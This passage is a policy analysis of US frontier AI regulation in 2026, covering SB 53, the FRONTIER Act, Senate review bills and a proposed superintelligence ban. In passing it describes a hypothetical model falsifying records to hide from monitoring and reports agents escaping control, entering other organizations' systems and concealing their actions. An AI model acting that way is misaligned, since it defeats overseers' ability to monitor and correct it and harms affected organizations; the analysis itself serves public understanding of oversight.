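California and New York require the company to publish a safety framework and follow it. Illinois will not require one until January 2028. If any of the development takes place in New York or Illinois, the company must also register with that state before the work begins and pay its share of the regulator's costs. In all three states, the company must send officials a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months. California lets the company choose a different schedule if it is reasonable, but New York and Illinois must agree to any change.

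The company must publish its transparency report by 3 May, when it releases the model. One document can serve all three states if the risk summaries are machine-readable, as Illinois requires.

At 9 a.m. on Monday 7 June, engineers find that the model has falsified records during ordinary work to hide its actions from the company's monitoring. They have good reason to believe that this materially increases catastrophic risk, so it is a critical safety incident. The company then faces these deadlines:

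- **Tuesday 8 June, 9 a.m.:** if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must have told an appropriate authority in each state.
- **Thursday 10 June, 9 a.m.:** it must have reported to New York's office and to both the emergency agency and the attorney general in Illinois.
- **Tuesday 22 June:** it must have reported to California's Office of Emergency Services.

In New York and Illinois, the reporting period starts when the company knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so it cannot wait for an internal inquiry to confirm it. In California, the period starts when the company discovers the incident, a date that is slightly more open to dispute. California's longer deadline helps the company very little, since it has to write a report by Thursday anyway, but California officials could learn of the incident 12 days after officials in the other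 two states.

If the company missed all three reports, it had no earlier violations, and each state treated the failure as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $3 million. That is 0.15% of its revenue, and the company might lose more from bad publicity.

The company must have its Illinois framework in place on 1 January 2028, when the duty to hire an auditor also begins.

### The first year of compliance

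Outsiders can see only part of how companies have complied with SB 53, because incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law. If a company failed to report an incident, the public might never know about it. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce annual reports with anonymized, aggregated information about incidents, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports.

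Published frameworks are weak evidence that SB 53 changed anything. The California legislature noted in the act that the major developers had already begun publishing frameworks voluntarily. It passed the law because their reporting was inconsistent and not always sufficient. Anthropic, for example, posted a framework written for SB 53 in December 2025, but it had published a voluntary safety policy since 2023. A better measure of the law's effect would be whether companies now disclose information they used to omit, or keep promises they might otherwise have dropped.

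In February 2026, Fortune reported an early dispute over such a promise. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The group argued that OpenAI's framework called for safeguards against misaligned behaviour in models with such strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if a model could also work autonomously over long periods, and said it had complied. The accusation does not establish a violation, but it shows how publishing frameworks can help enforcement, since the Midas Project could compare what OpenAI had promised with what it had released.

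The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta has been building an AI accountability programme. The investigation concerns sexual images of people that xAI's chatbot produced without their consent, so it is weak evidence of how strictly Bonta will enforce the catastrophic risk rules. In February, Wiener thought it was too soon to judge the law's effectiveness.

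SB 53 also does not require independent review of the frameworks. Singer and colleagues argue that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models, and that early decisions about how detailed frameworks must be will shape the state's approach for years. Until Illinois audits begin in 2028, independent reviews depend largely on companies' voluntary arrangements and on outside groups with time to read long technical documents.

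### Whether self-written standards change anything

The most common criticism of SB 53 is that companies write the rules they must follow. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compared the statute with a set of principles for AI governance and found only partial or vague alignment. It concluded that the law yields "disclosure of intentions", but that managing catastrophic risk requires demonstrated capabilities, verified compliance and institutions to oversee both.

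In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that California has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their commitments, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Even Newsom, who signed the bill, said it "does a little, not enough".

Disclosure laws also give companies a reason to keep their commitments vague. A company that promises only "appropriate" tests can hardly break its promise, so a careful company that promises specific tests before every release takes on more legal risk. A developer can rewrite a commitment that becomes inconvenient, but it has to publish the change and a justification.

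Defenders reply that the promises in a company's framework now have legal force. A company could once quietly ignore its own policy, but doing so can now lead to a lawsuit. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into public ones that others can evaluate and enforce. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) adds that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Tests written into law in 2025, for example, might already need replacing.

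Singer and colleagues similarly argue that legislators risk locking in ineffective rules if they act too early and leaving the public exposed if they wait. Disclosure gives legislators evidence for writing better rules later, and companies have much of the expertise needed to produce that evidence. The argument depends on legislators using the evidence and on companies providing enough detail to make it useful.

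The critics are right that disclosure cannot guarantee an adequate standard. The Illinois audit only partly addresses this problem, since the auditor checks whether a company followed the law and its own framework, and a weak framework could pass. But the critics are wrong to conclude that such laws change little. The laws make broken promises punishable, let the public compare competitors' policies and bring some incidents to officials' attention. These effects are probably modest where a company's promises are vague, and small penalties weaken them further.

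### The compelled-speech objection

The First Amendment protects a right not to speak, and courts apply that right to companies. A developer could argue that a state violates it by making the developer publish its views on whether its products might cause a catastrophe.

State disclosure laws are easiest to defend in court when they require plain facts about a product. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court upheld a rule that lawyers who advertised "no win, no fee" had to mention that clients might still owe court costs. Under *Zauderer*, a state can require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate aim, such as preventing deception, and is not unduly burdensome. A model's release date and supported languages are clearly information of this kind.

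The Supreme Court limited that principle in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice about state-funded services that included abortion. The Court held that the notice requirement was probably unconstitutional, partly because the notice concerned services the state provided and partly because abortion is a controversial subject. SB 53 differs on the first point because developers describe their own models in their own words.

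However, a disclosure law may violate the First Amendment even if it lets companies choose their own words. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, considered a law that made social media companies write reports on how they defined and moderated hate speech, disinformation and similar material. The court found that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it forced the companies to take positions on contested subjects.

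A developer could make the same argument about risk assessments. Whether a model might help someone build a biological weapon is partly a matter of judgment, and the subject would be hard to call uncontroversial when the president has called the danger from AI a hoax. Keeping reports confidential between developers and officials might not make the requirement constitutional. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the same appeals court applied the First Amendment to a requirement that companies assess online risks to children and give the assessments to the state on request, and found it probably unconstitutional.

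Yet the best reply also comes from *NetChoice*, where the court suggested that companies might acceptably be required to measure and report risks other than children seeing harmful content. Its concern was that assessing that particular risk effectively enlisted companies in judging lawful speech. SB 53 deals with mass-casualty weapons, autonomous crimes and models that escape control. Only the weapons risk involves information a model gives users, and the law excludes information already publicly available in a similar form.

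If a court treated the risk summaries as more than factual disclosure, California would have to meet a stricter test. Under the strictest version, the state would have to show that the law was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Preventing mass deaths would surely count as compelling. It would be harder to show that a less intrusive rule, such as reporting only actual incidents, could not achieve enough.

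The requirements to disclose basic facts in a transparency report and to report incidents look fairly secure against a court challenge, while the requirements to publish a framework and risk summaries are more vulnerable. Because SB 53 is severable, a court could strike down one requirement and leave the others in force. The Ninth Circuit's decisions do not bind federal courts in New York or Illinois, so nearly identical provisions could survive in one state and fail in another.

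## Visibility rules and the federal proposals for them

Visibility rules would give officials confidential information about which models a company is running in-house and what has gone wrong with them. In an emergency, officials would want this information as well as the plans in the safety framework on the company's website. Most of the serious federal proposals of 2026 include visibility rules.

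### What officials cannot learn from published documents

Published documents come too late to warn officials about a training run. Under the state laws, a company publishes its report when it releases a model, which may be months after training ended. If officials knew when a large run began, they could prepare tests and check how well the company was protecting the model's weights, which a thief could copy long before release.

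The New Indian Express' *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* reports that OpenAI cancelled the release of its Astra 6.1 model in late September because it failed to meet safety standards in internal tests. No federal statute required OpenAI to tell officials the test results or whether its staff would keep using the model.

Officials also depend on companies to learn about incidents. The weekend before it cancelled Astra 6.1, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had accessed the websites of three federal agencies. The agencies might have noticed the visits, but OpenAI was much better placed to know that the visitors were agents that had escaped its control.

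A developer that wants to avoid the rules will not report itself, so officials may also need to know who rents or owns large amounts of compute. A training run above 10^26 operations typically occupies tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months. Cloud companies could report customers who rent that many chips, much as banks report suspicious transfers.

Visibility also has drawbacks. Each confidential report gives foreign spies another document to steal from the government, and companies may write less down if they know that officials will read it. The public also cannot tell whether officials acted on a confidential warning. These are good reasons to limit what companies must report and to publish summaries later, but weaker reasons to require no reports at all.

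### From Biden's reporting order to the Senate testing bills

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, included most of these visibility rules. Companies had to notify the government of any training run above 10^26 operations and describe their security measures, who held the model's weights and how the model performed in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations. Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power. The order did not require companies to report incidents.

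Biden based these duties on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president collect information from companies about the country's industrial capacity. Critics thought it was a stretch to use a law about military supplies to supervise general-purpose software, and no court settled the question. The Commerce Department proposed a rule for quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not finalized it when Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

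In December 2024, Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues from both parties introduced S. 5616, which would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department to guard against biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks from frontier models. The bill lapsed within weeks, when that Congress ended and Romney retired.

In September 2025, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, which would go further by making tests compulsory. Developers of models above 10^26 operations would have to join an Energy Department testing programme and hand over material such as code and model weights on request. A company that refused could not release its model and would owe at least $1 million for each day it broke the rule. The Energy Department is a plausible choice because its laboratories design nuclear weapons and run some of the world's fastest computers. Roll Call's *Congress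 continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that Hawley again called, in a Washington Post article on 29 September, for mandatory national security tests before release.

### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in July 2026. Trahan has been rewriting it since, so the details here come from the July text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The bill combines disclosure requirements with visibility rules and gives larger developers more duties.

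| Tier | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Also publish a safety framework, hire an annual auditor, register, and report on risks from internal use |
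| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Also hire an independent verification organization |

The spending test is meant to cover companies that spend investors' money for years before they have many customers. California's $500 million revenue threshold would miss some of them. But a company has to meet both the revenue test and the spending test to move up a tier, so a laboratory with $20 billion to spend and no product would stay in the bottom tier, which doesn't require an audit or a published framework.

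Developers in all three tiers would report critical safety incidents to a new official, the under secretary of commerce for AI security, within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had occurred. If an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency.

The FRONTIER Act defines an incident much more broadly than California's SB 53 does. It would count a theft of model weights or a loss of control even if nobody is hurt, while SB 53 requires an injury. Under the bill, OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face hack, assuming its agents ran on a frontier model. But the bill does not define "loss of control", so a company could argue that a brief escape from a test environment does not qualify.

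A large developer would also send the under secretary a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, normally every three months. It would have to register and name its main owners before developing or operating a frontier model. Officials would therefore have a list of frontier companies, but they would not be notified of each training run. The bill also does not require cloud companies to report who rents their chips, so officials would know less about those customers than they would have under Biden's order.

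Two provisions address the complaint that companies write their own standards. The under secretary would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days of enactment. The under secretary would also receive the full version of any document a company redacted before publishing.

A developer that broke these rules would face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a new violation. A developer that filed an incident report 30 days late could therefore owe up to $30 million, while California's maximum for a single violation is $1 million. State attorneys general could also choose to receive the reports and sue for the penalties, so the law could still be enforced if the Justice Department had little interest in doing so.

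### Independent verification organizations

Large developers would hire an auditor every year to check whether they had followed their own frameworks. Very large developers would also need an independent verification organization, a federally licensed private body, to judge whether their frameworks were good enough.

The organization would have access to the company's unredacted records, staff and systems. It would report to the company and the under secretary at the same time, at least every six months. The company would then have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the organization would give its opinion of the plan a week later. If new information undermined an earlier favourable finding, the organization would have to send a supplementary report within seven days.

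The bill's central test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. Two competent organizations could easily disagree about how much a model would have to speed up drug research to justify a small chance of helping someone start an epidemic. The bill largely lets the organizations choose their own methods, but each would submit a plan for the under secretary to approve.

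A company would choose its own verifier, so it might look for a lenient one. The bill tries to prevent this through rules on conflicts of interest and an annual report to Congress on how independent the verifiers are. The under secretary would also have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

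Yet the bill also protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few firms would accept the work, since a single disaster could bankrupt them. But this protection may be too broad, because a careless verifier could lose its licence but would almost never have to pay damages.

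A verification organization could not stop a release, and the bill itself would not require a company to make every change the organization recommends. The under secretary's regulations could require corrective action in some circumstances. If the organization found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary, who could issue an emergency order.

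These duties would also start late. If Congress enacted the bill on 1 March 2027, the rules for licences would be due by 28 August. Very large developers would have a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier. If the under secretary granted that licence in December 2027, developers could wait until December 2028 to hire one, a month before Trump leaves office.

### Emergency orders

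The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This power would apply to frontier developers of any size, and would also cover modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs.

The secretary would begin with a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the danger was too imminent. If the secretary served an order on day 0 and the company requested a hearing on day 10, the last day allowed, the secretary would have until day 40 to hold the hearing and decide. The secretary would need to show adequate evidence for the order. The provisional order would lapse by day 45.

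Before then, the secretary could replace it with a final order, which would require a written finding and last 90 days. The secretary could renew a final order any number of times, for up to 90 days each, but would need a new finding based on current facts each time. A company that defied an order could owe $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

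Companies have some reason to worry about this power. Courts could hear only constitutional challenges to a provisional order until the secretary issued a final one, so an official could stop a company's most valuable product for 45 days on a preliminary judgment. If the secretary let the order lapse, the company might never get a ruling on whether it was justified. The bill limits this danger by requiring new facts for a second provisional order against the same activity and by making the secretary notify Congress within three days.

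The same section would also restrain the government. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes it as the only way any federal actor could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk, and the text applies this to the president too. Companies might welcome that after June, when sudden export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. But officials could still act on other grounds, and Trump may dislike a law that narrows his options.

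### Objections to the bill

Critics can fairly complain that the under secretary would receive incident reports but have little power to investigate them. The bill requires a report to include only the date, the reason the event counts as an incident and whether it involved internal use, though regulations could add more. The bill grants no power to subpoena documents or witnesses. By contrast, the National Transportation Safety Board can compel evidence after a plane crash.

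This criticism is overstated for the largest companies. The under secretary could order a new assessment of a very large developer at any time, including after an incident, and could demand the verifier's full report and supporting materials. The criticism does hold for companies in the lower two tiers. They could send short, vague reports, and the government might have to sue to learn more.

Funding is another weakness of the bill, which would create a new office and give it 180 days to write three sets of regulations, but appropriates no money. The registration fees would pay only for the registry. Congress often creates an office in one law and funds it in another, so the office could still get money later. But supporters would have to win a second vote in Congress, and the spending bill would also need the president's signature.

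The under secretary could raise the compute threshold but never lower it, even if better algorithms made smaller training runs dangerous. This conflicts slightly with the bill's instruction to account for better algorithms when setting thresholds, since the most obvious adjustment would be to lower them. The one-way rule does protect small companies from an agency that wants to regulate more of them, and Congress could lower the threshold itself. But Congress has been slow to pass any frontier AI law, so it is poorly suited to making a change that may be needed every year.

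The June draft contained whistleblower protections, but the FRONTIER Act has none. An employee, like any member of the public, could report an incident confidentially, but a company that identified the employee could fire them without breaking this law. State protections might help in some cases. Without employee reports, the under secretary would have few ways to discover an incident that a company had hidden, so this omission is probably the Act's most damaging and one of the easiest to fix.

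Industry groups have raised the opposite objection. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology trade group, told ArcaMax that the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing duties could put trade secrets at risk. The July bill partly addresses this concern by letting companies require auditors to read sensitive documents on site and bar them from making copies.

### What officials can see without a statute

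CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, has relied on voluntary agreements. In August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. The office continued under the new president and was renamed CAISI in June 2025. It cannot force a company to submit a model, and a future commerce secretary could close it. The June draft would have established CAISI in statute, while the FRONTIER Act gives the new powers it creates to the under secretary.

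Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, gave the leading role to the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's main electronic intelligence service. According to the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of how well they can hack. The order does not mention CAISI, but it gives the director of CAISI's parent agency a consulting role.

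A test of ability avoids the main weakness of a compute threshold, because it would cover a model that hacks well even if the model was trained with little compute. But it can be applied only once a model exists. This test also covers only cyber abilities, so it could miss a model that is mediocre at hacking but excellent at designing biological viruses.

Developers may ask whether a model qualifies before they submit it for review. The 30-day review period is a maximum, so a company could offer two days, or none, and still comply. Even these terms were hard to agree on. Trump cancelled a signing event in May because he disliked an earlier version, and he told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China, PBS reported.

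The agencies had 60 days to design the arrangement. On 4 August, just after that deadline, the Office of Sen. Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026) announced a letter from Mark Warner and other Democratic senators questioning how the administration was carrying out the order. They called its oversight unpredictable and its standards for judging a model's security risk opaque. The senators are the administration's political opponents, but their complaint about opacity is plausible, because a company would struggle to prepare for a classified test.

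Companies agreed to even less in the accord of 29 September. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page document. Each company is supposed to monitor what its models can do, have an internal team check its controls, hire an outside evaluator, and have independent board members oversee the process. The evaluators report to the board, and none of these steps requires the company to tell officials anything. Amazon's founder and the heads of Microsoft attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign.

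Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." This summary is a little harsh, because outside evaluation can catch problems that a company's own staff miss. But the accord gives the government almost no new information.

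### The AI Safety Board bill

On the day of the accord, Warner asked the Senate to pass a bill that would have given officials much more than the accord did. According to Roll Call, a new AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department would set enforceable technical standards. Frontier developers would give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release, adopt safety plans, and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

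An earlier Warner bill, S. 5061, would have required companies to submit models to the NSA at least 21 days before release and fined those that failed to comply at least $100,000 a day, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). The new version more than doubled the review period and assigned the review to a civilian body.

Warner sought unanimous consent for the new version, called the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. Under this procedure, the Senate passes a bill immediately unless a senator objects. Ted Cruz objected, and the bill failed. Warner's office confirmed this account to a local newspaper, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026).

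Cruz told the Senate that the bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and that he wanted a role for independent judges. He also wanted any federal standard to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, and warned against legislating hastily while the country was racing China. Cruz was still negotiating his own catastrophic risk bill, so he also had a tactical reason to object.

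Warner described the bill as "pared down as possible". He argued for early access on the grounds that reports after an incident come too late. In an interview for The Straits Times' *'I'm not a doomer'*, he criticized the Cruz–Klobuchar proposal for relying too much on such reports: "We can't wait to have an incident and then look back". Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii and a co-sponsor, doubted that companies preparing for enormous stock market launches would regulate themselves if it hurt their share price.

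Cruz's concern about concentrated power is serious because a board that can write binding standards and inspect every new model could favour some companies or delay others. A right to appeal to a court would address much of it, and the FRONTIER Act provides one for final emergency orders. His objection to haste is stronger, because Warner was asking the Senate to create a regulator without a committee vote or a chance to amend the text, on a bill that did not yet have a number.

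The failure is weak evidence of how many senators support early access, because one objection was enough to cause it. On 16 September, John Kennedy of Louisiana tried to pass a bill requiring developers to build a shutdown switch into advanced models, but his fellow Republican Rand Paul blocked it with a single objection, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul feared that the requirement would spread to search engines and medical software.

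### How visibility rules fare on the four tests

The federal measures differ most in what officials get before a model's release and whether they can insist on it.

| Measure | What officials get before release | Compulsory? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Notice of training, security details and test results | Yes | Revoked in January 2025 |
| S. 2938 | Code, weights and a chance to test the model | Yes | Lapses in January unless passed |
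| FRONTIER Act | Incident reports, summaries of internal risks and verifiers' reports | Yes | Lapses in January unless passed; Trahan is revising it |
| AI Safety Board bill | At least 45 days' access | Yes | Blocked in September; lapses in January unless passed |
| Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 days' access | No | In effect |
| September accord | Nothing specified | No | In effect |

Congress can impose visibility rules under its power to regulate interstate commerce, since frontier developers sell their products nationwide. Companies could raise the compelled-speech objection against written risk assessments, but it applies poorly to a duty to report a theft or let officials test a product. Trade secrets are a harder issue, because the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that the government could owe a company compensation for disclosing secrets it had promised to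 protect. Congress can largely avoid this problem by keeping the reports confidential, as the FRONTIER Act does. A president acting alone would have to rely on an older statute, as Biden did, and would probably face a stronger legal challenge.

Agreement is the hardest test for visibility rules, but they have a better chance of passing it than most frontier regulation. Democrats would need 13 Republican senators for cloture in the outgoing Congress, but only four in the Congress that begins in January 2027. Kennedy, who wants a compulsory shutdown switch, is a plausible recruit alongside Hawley, though supporting one mandate does not commit a senator to another. Some of the industry is also willing to accept such rules. Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* reported in June that OpenAI was recommending mandatory review of models.

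Trump has shown signs of both opposing and accepting new AI rules. Hours before the White House released the accord, he promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI and said that the Justice Department and the FBI already provided regulation, according to Mint's *Trump vows to never stifle AI as he gathers with tech executives*. Yet the accord he signed states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. A bill requiring outside audits would turn part of the accord into law, and he could present it that way.

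Trump would find some visibility rules much easier to accept than others. Registration and incident reports cost a company little and delay nothing. A 45-day review would delay every major release, and he objected to a much milder review in May. Emergency orders would rarely affect anyone, but they would give officials an explicit power to stop a model, which is hard to reconcile with his promise. If Democrats have to drop something to get his signature, they would most likely drop early access and emergency orders.

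Enforcement depends on whether officials can recognize a bad report. The NSA and CAISI have people who can test models, but the FRONTIER Act's under secretary would start without a budget and compete with AI companies for the same engineers. Private verifiers would supply some of the missing expertise for checking the largest developers. For smaller ones, officials would have to rely on the threat of daily fines and on insiders willing to risk their jobs.

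A statute would last longer than the present arrangements. Biden's reporting duty lasted 15 months. In January 2025 the new administration also dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, which another Biden order had created, while they were investigating a Chinese intrusion into American telephone networks. Congress could prevent a repeat by writing the duties into law, but how well they worked would still depend on the administration. The commerce secretary would choose the under secretary without a Senate vote, and could pick someone who would not read the reports.

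## Compute caps and what they would limit

Under a visibility rule, officials who learned of a dangerous training run could prepare for the resulting model, but in most cases they could not stop the run. A compute cap would make the run illegal. It is the strictest of the three kinds of rule and has the least support in Congress. By early November, the main bill with a cap had 13 backers in the House, all Democrats.

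### What counts as a cap

A cap either forbids training above a set amount of compute or requires permission for it. A rule is not a cap if it lets developers start a training run of any size unless officials intervene.

| Rule | What happens if officials do nothing | Cap? |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to report runs above 10^26 operations | The developer files its report and trains | No |
| Emergency order against one model | No order exists, so everyone may train | No |
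| Compulsory wait before a new model helps build the next | The wait runs out | No |
| Compulsory testing before release | The developer may train but not release | No |
| Licence for runs above a fixed number | The developer may not start | Yes |
| Pause on runs above a fixed number | Training remains illegal | Yes |

An emergency order, such as the one in the FRONTIER Act, is not a compute cap because it would leave competitors free to train larger models. The AI Kill Switch Act is not a cap for the same reason. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order action against dangerous systems, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

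The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, S. 2938, would make testing compulsory but restrict only deployment, according to its text on Congress.wiki, so a developer could still train a model of any size. But few companies would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model they might never be allowed to sell, so a slow testing office could discourage large training runs almost as much as a cap would.

A mandatory waiting period limits how quickly a company can move from one model to the next, but not how large each model can be. It would become a temporary compute cap if the law also banned larger training runs until the period ended.

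A pause on training above a fixed number of operations is a compute cap, even if Congress means it to last only a few months. The best-known earlier call for a pause, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute in March 2023, asked laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, but did not say how to measure power. A limit on operations is a cruder standard, but a prosecutor can check whether a developer exceeded it.

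### How large a run each limit allows

Developers can estimate training compute with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of words that the model learns from. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter.

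Suppose a developer trains a model with 200 billion parameters (2×10^11) on 20 trillion tokens (2×10^13). The run takes 6 × 2×10^11 × 2×10^13 = 2.4×10^25 operations. A cap of 10^25 operations would make the run illegal, but it is too small to make the company a frontier developer under California law, which sets the threshold at 10^26.

The time a run takes depends on the hardware. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each rated at about 10^15 operations a second and achieving 40% of that in practice, performs 4×10^19 operations a second and would reach 10^26 in about 29 days. The 200-billion-parameter model would take a week, and a run of 10^25 operations would take less than three days. If each chip cost $2 an hour to rent, a run at the lower limit of 10^25 operations would cost about $14 million, which many more companies can afford than the roughly $140 million for a run at the higher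 limit of 10^26.

The formula counts only the active parameters in "mixture of experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula therefore gives about 3.3×10^24 operations, a third of the lower limit, though the model competed with the best American ones of its day.

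By June 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, had identified more than 30 models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Far fewer, including xAI's Grok 3, had passed 10^26. Both counts must be higher now, since the largest training runs have been growing about fourfold a year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26.

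The first model above the lower limit was probably GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in 2022 with about 2×10^25 operations, by Epoch's estimate. A cap at 10^25 would therefore prevent both the new training runs that most worry its supporters and a repeat of GPT-4's four-year-old run.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders introduced S. 5493 on 23 September 2026, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day. The bill would temporarily cap compute at 10^25 operations and permanently ban certain AI abilities, regardless of how much compute was used to produce them.

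The permanent ban covers artificial superintelligence. The Next Web's *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (2026) reports that the bill defines this as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. This definition is narrower than the one in the sponsors' summary of 3 September, which covered systems that "match" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks. Under the earlier wording, a prosecutor might have argued that superintelligence was already on sale, because OpenAI's president said on 3 September that its new Astra model might qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*.

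The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to deceive people, modify their own functions or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Crowell & Moring lists other criteria, such as speeding up AI research, breaking into secured systems and continuing to run after a person tries to shut the system down, but treats them as part of the definition of superintelligence.

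This part of the bill could affect companies sooner than the ban on superintelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed incidents in 2026 in which their models got into other organizations' systems without permission, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. OpenAI's agents also tried to hide what they were doing. If one such incident is enough to show that a model has a banned characteristic, the bill might ban some existing models.

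The cap would take effect immediately. It would also stop developers from deploying large systems they had not yet released, though existing models could apparently remain on the market. Taken literally, the ban on modifying covered systems would even stop a company from retraining a model to fix a safety flaw, so the law would need an exception for repairs.

The pause would last until the new cabinet-level department was ready, and setting up an agency can be slow. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened in July 2011, a year after Congress created it, and waited two more years for the Senate to confirm a director. Opponents of regulation had a reason to block that appointment, but here they would have a reason to speed up the process, because doing so would end the pause sooner. A president who disliked the pause could staff the department quickly, have it write weak rules and declare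 it ready.

After the pause, the cap would become a licensing system. A company that wanted to build or sell advanced AI would have to obtain a charter from the department, submit a plan before development and get approval before public release. The department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous model from the internet, change it or disable it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

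The maximum prison term of 20 years would apply to company decision-makers and unaffiliated "rogue actors" who recklessly broke the rules. Others could face a ten-year ban from the industry. The sponsors compare the prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Under the general federal law on fines, individuals could face fines of up to $250,000, or twice the gain or loss, according to Live Trading News' *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment*, an opinion article hostile to the bill. An executive who had made $100 million from a banned model could be fined $200 million.

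Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk describes this as forced dissolution, while Live Trading News says a company would lose its federal charter and forfeit assets and intellectual property. The difference would matter a good deal to Google, which has many businesses besides AI.

The House bill grew from nine co-sponsors to 12 by early November, all Democrats. Neither chamber had held a hearing or a vote on it. The House version went to the Oversight Committee and the Senate version went to the Commerce Committee. Both lapse in January, and Sanders and Casar could then reintroduce the bill under Democratic chairs. Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, an original co-sponsor, wants a pause and a ban on superintelligence at the top of the party's agenda "on day 1".

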